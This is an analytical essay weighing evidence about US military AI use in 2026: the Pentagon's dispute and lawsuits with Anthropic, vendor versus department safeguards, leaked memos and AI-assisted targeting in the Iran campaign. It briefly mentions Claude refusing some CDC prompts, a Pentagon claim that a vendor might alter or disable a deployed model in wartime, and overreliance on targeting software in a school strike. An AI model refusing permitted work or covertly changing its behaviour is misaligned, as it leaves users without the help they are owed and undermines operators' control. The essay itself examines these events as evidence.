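In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. Hegseth is well placed to state DoD's priorities, and the AI strategy he signed that month includes the same comparison, so the remark was deliberate. But the speech and the strategy express the same decision, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

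The speech is good evidence of what Hegseth intended, but it offers almost no evidence of what military programs have done. He did not say that any program had skipped a test, or how imperfect a system could be before he would hold it back. He was also speaking at a technology company, where he had reason to emphasize speed. NPR quoted the speech in its article on GAO's survey, but the gaps that GAO found predate the speech. Only later records, such as a waiver or a shortened test plan, could show that the speech had changed practice.

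Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave one of the clearest assurances of human control. DefenseScoop reported that he said in a March 11, 2026, video about the war with Iran, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The news article *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at a Pentagon briefing in April. The repetition adds little evidence, because it came from the same person with the same reasons to reassure the public.

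Cooper was in a good position to know his command's procedures, but he was not under oath, and he can't have watched the decision on each of the more than 5,500 targets that US forces had hit by March 11. His statement is fairly good evidence that the procedures include human approval, because many people in his command would know if they didn't, and one of them might say so. It is poor evidence of how carefully people review targets, because someone who approves a target after glancing at a screen has still made the final decision.

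### What the Anthropic dispute put on record

DoD has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and a version for national security work, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, DoD told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those two prohibitions.

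DoD's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said DoD had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. DoD also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He offered to help DoD move to another supplier if they could not agree.

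Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use emergency powers to force the company to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused DoD's terms on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally made the designation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

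The emails are strong evidence of what each side asked for, because Michael and Amodei wrote them to negotiate with each other, not to persuade a judge. DoD's written case for the designation is much weaker. It consisted entirely of a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. DoD did not rebut this evidence, though doing so would have helped its case.

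Michael's memo is also evidence that Claude was part of military operations. In it, he complains that Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations. He was trying to justify excluding the company and had no obvious reason to invent the use, so the memo is better evidence than an anonymous quotation would be, though it does not show what Claude did. According to Michael's declaration, the complaint concerned a comment by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei had told DoD before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

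### Where the lawsuits stand

There are two cases because DoD relied on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: refused to suspend the exclusion |
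| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for DoD, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Expected government appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed October 13 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

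The appeals court, applying the other statute, held that DoD "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would likely agree to the rehearing, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision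 on the request was publicly known by early December.

It is therefore accurate to say either that a court found the blacklisting illegal or that a court upheld it. In practice, DoD can so far keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot enforce the wider ban on its contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

The rulings are less useful as evidence about AI safeguards. The appeals court left it to the Secretary to balance risks from new technology, so it did not have to decide whether he had balanced them well. Neither case was about whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether DoD follows Directive 3000.09.

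The designation also does not prove that DoD stopped using Claude in March. DoD's Chief Information Officer gave components up to 180 days to remove Claude, and three weeks later Lin blocked the designation under the first statute.

### Vendor safeguards and department safeguards

Anthropic's two limits were a vendor's safeguard, weak in practice. Lin's order describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see DoD's prompts or directly observe how DoD used the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system that records them can't block anything. If DoD had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from DoD, a contractor or the press.

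The limits could still have mattered. DoD's lawyers might have advised against a use that breached a contract, and a program manager who wanted to put Claude in an autonomous weapon would have had to get around a written prohibition. DoD's determination to remove the limits suggests that officials either expected the limits to constrain them someday or objected in principle to a company setting any, and the record fits both explanations.

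How a vendor trains a model also affects what the model will do, whatever the contract allows. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because such safeguards are part of the model, DoD can lose one by switching suppliers, even if no contract or policy mentions it. It could also gain one if the new model is more reliable.

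DoD's own safeguards, which include Directive 3000.09, human approval of targets and testing, remain in place when a vendor leaves. The court record contains rare evidence that DoD carries out the testing. According to Anthropic, before each new Claude model enters operational use, DoD and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic gave this account to show that DoD could detect sabotage, and DoD did not dispute it, even though it weakened DoD's case. The court's order does not specify what score a model needs to pass or whether the prompts include choosing targets.

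A critic can say that DoD fought to remove a vendor's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It would be wrong to say DoD repealed its own ban, because it never had one.

In May 2026, DoD reached agreements with other AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that DoD had recruited OpenAI and others to take over Anthropic's role. The agreements support Hegseth's claim that other suppliers would accept DoD's terms. The word "operational" suggests that DoD wants the models for more than office work, but the agreements don't show how DoD has used the models.

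The phrase "lawful operational use" also doesn't rule out safeguards, since other clauses or technical controls could limit what a model does. OpenAI and DoD had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" in their earlier deal, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. But he was criticizing a rival that had just won business from DoD, and OpenAI had just as clear an interest in describing its safeguards favorably. Outsiders would need the contract and some test results to judge the safeguards.

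### Checking a leaked document

When a leaked document appeared matters as well as whether it is real. DoD later cited Amodei's leaked message in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the news site The Information published it on March 4, the day after Hegseth made the designation. Even if the message is authentic, it can't explain the designation unless DoD had seen it earlier, and nothing in the record suggests that it had.

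To judge whether a leak is real, a reader can ask:

- Did the reporter obtain the document, or did a source only describe it?
- Has DoD confirmed or denied it?
- Did a second outlet obtain it independently, or just repeat the first report?
- Is it a draft or a final version, with a date, a signer and a list of recipients?

A source's description of a document is weaker evidence than the document itself, because the source chooses what to mention and may misremember it. A draft shows what somebody proposed, which may be the opposite of what is in the final version. Even a real, final document can mislead if the person who leaked it held back a later correction.

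The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent reported on December 2, 2026, does well on most of these questions. DefenseScoop obtained the memo itself, a one-page document dated November 30 and sent to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies. Vincent names the two officials who issued it, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project to set up the command. The memo had been issued, so it was not a draft, and a forgery would be easy to expose with so many recipients.

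Confirmation of the memo is weaker. DefenseScoop had asked DoD for comment but had no reply when it published, and the article quotes the memo without reproducing it. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), from another outlet, had reported in September that Hegseth planned to create the command. That makes the memo more plausible but doesn't confirm it, since anyone inventing a memo would also have known about the announcement.

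The memo calls for DoD to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to start limited operations by October 1, 2027. A nomination in early January would be further evidence that the memo is real, but a missed deadline would be weak evidence that it isn't, because DoD often misses its own deadlines.

The memo is very probably authentic. It is good evidence of the project's schedule, but not evidence that anyone met it. Nothing Vincent quotes from the memo concerns testing or the senior review of autonomous weapons.

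### How the 2025 press rules affect what reporters learn

In October 2025, DoD introduced rules under which reporters could lose their building passes for soliciting information that officials had not cleared for release, even if it was unclassified. Most large news organizations rejected the rules and gave up their passes. The New York Times sued over the rules that December, so their status may have changed.

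DefenseScoop's December memo shows that leaks continued. But reporters without passes have fewer chance conversations with staff and more trouble finding a second person to confirm or correct a story. Officials may also be more afraid to talk. The remaining sources may be those with the strongest motives, such as people who oppose a decision or lost their jobs.

The rules also make it harder to compare years. If reporters published fewer stories about failed AI tests in 2026 than in 2024, DoD might have had fewer failures, or reporters might have heard about fewer of them. A rise would be somewhat more informative, because it would have happened despite the rules.

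### What is known about AI in the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the best-documented recent case of AI in military targeting, but outsiders still know little about how people reviewed the targets.

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Officials said it on the record | Central Command used AI tools to sift through data and speed up decisions |
| Officials said it, but outsiders can't check it | A person made every final decision to strike |
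| Rests on unnamed sources | Maven recommended a school in the town of Minab as a target, and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike |
| Not public | Who approved each target, what they saw, how long they took and how often they rejected a recommendation |

The claims about Minab come from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Those officials were in a good position to know, but readers can't tell which of them said what, or whether the review's final conclusions will match their accounts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says Bloomberg listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Its headline is wrong because the Pentagon has not published a finding and because the officials described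 AI as only one of several causes.

The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that an analyst warned about the data before the strike, according to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026). A second outlet therefore supports the account of flawed intelligence, though the two newspapers may have shared sources. The translation's headline credits the Journal while its summary credits Bloomberg, so a story's origin can become unclear when other sites repeat it.

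These reports are compatible with Kane and Chaudhry's view that the evidence pointed to bad data rather than a distinct AI error. If Maven drew on an old record that listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target. People would then have relied too much on AI by approving the recommendation without checking the record.

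Expert opinion doesn't settle what happened in the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Both men know the subject well, but neither is known to have seen the records. Even if Petraeus is right, the human review may have been inadequate.

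Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), although the United States had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. The changes suggest that commanders saw weaknesses in the earlier procedures, but public pressure might also have prompted them, so they do not confirm any particular account of what went wrong.

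Observers can't tell from the campaign's speed how carefully people worked, either. Kane and Chaudhry give a figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing them all in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have had about 72 minutes. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

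The rate at which reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations would be more informative. If they rejected 15%, they were clearly evaluating at least some of the recommendations. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that reviewers trusted the software too much or that its recommendations were nearly always good. To find out which, investigators would have to recheck a sample of approved targets against the intelligence available at the time, which only people with access to the classified files can do.
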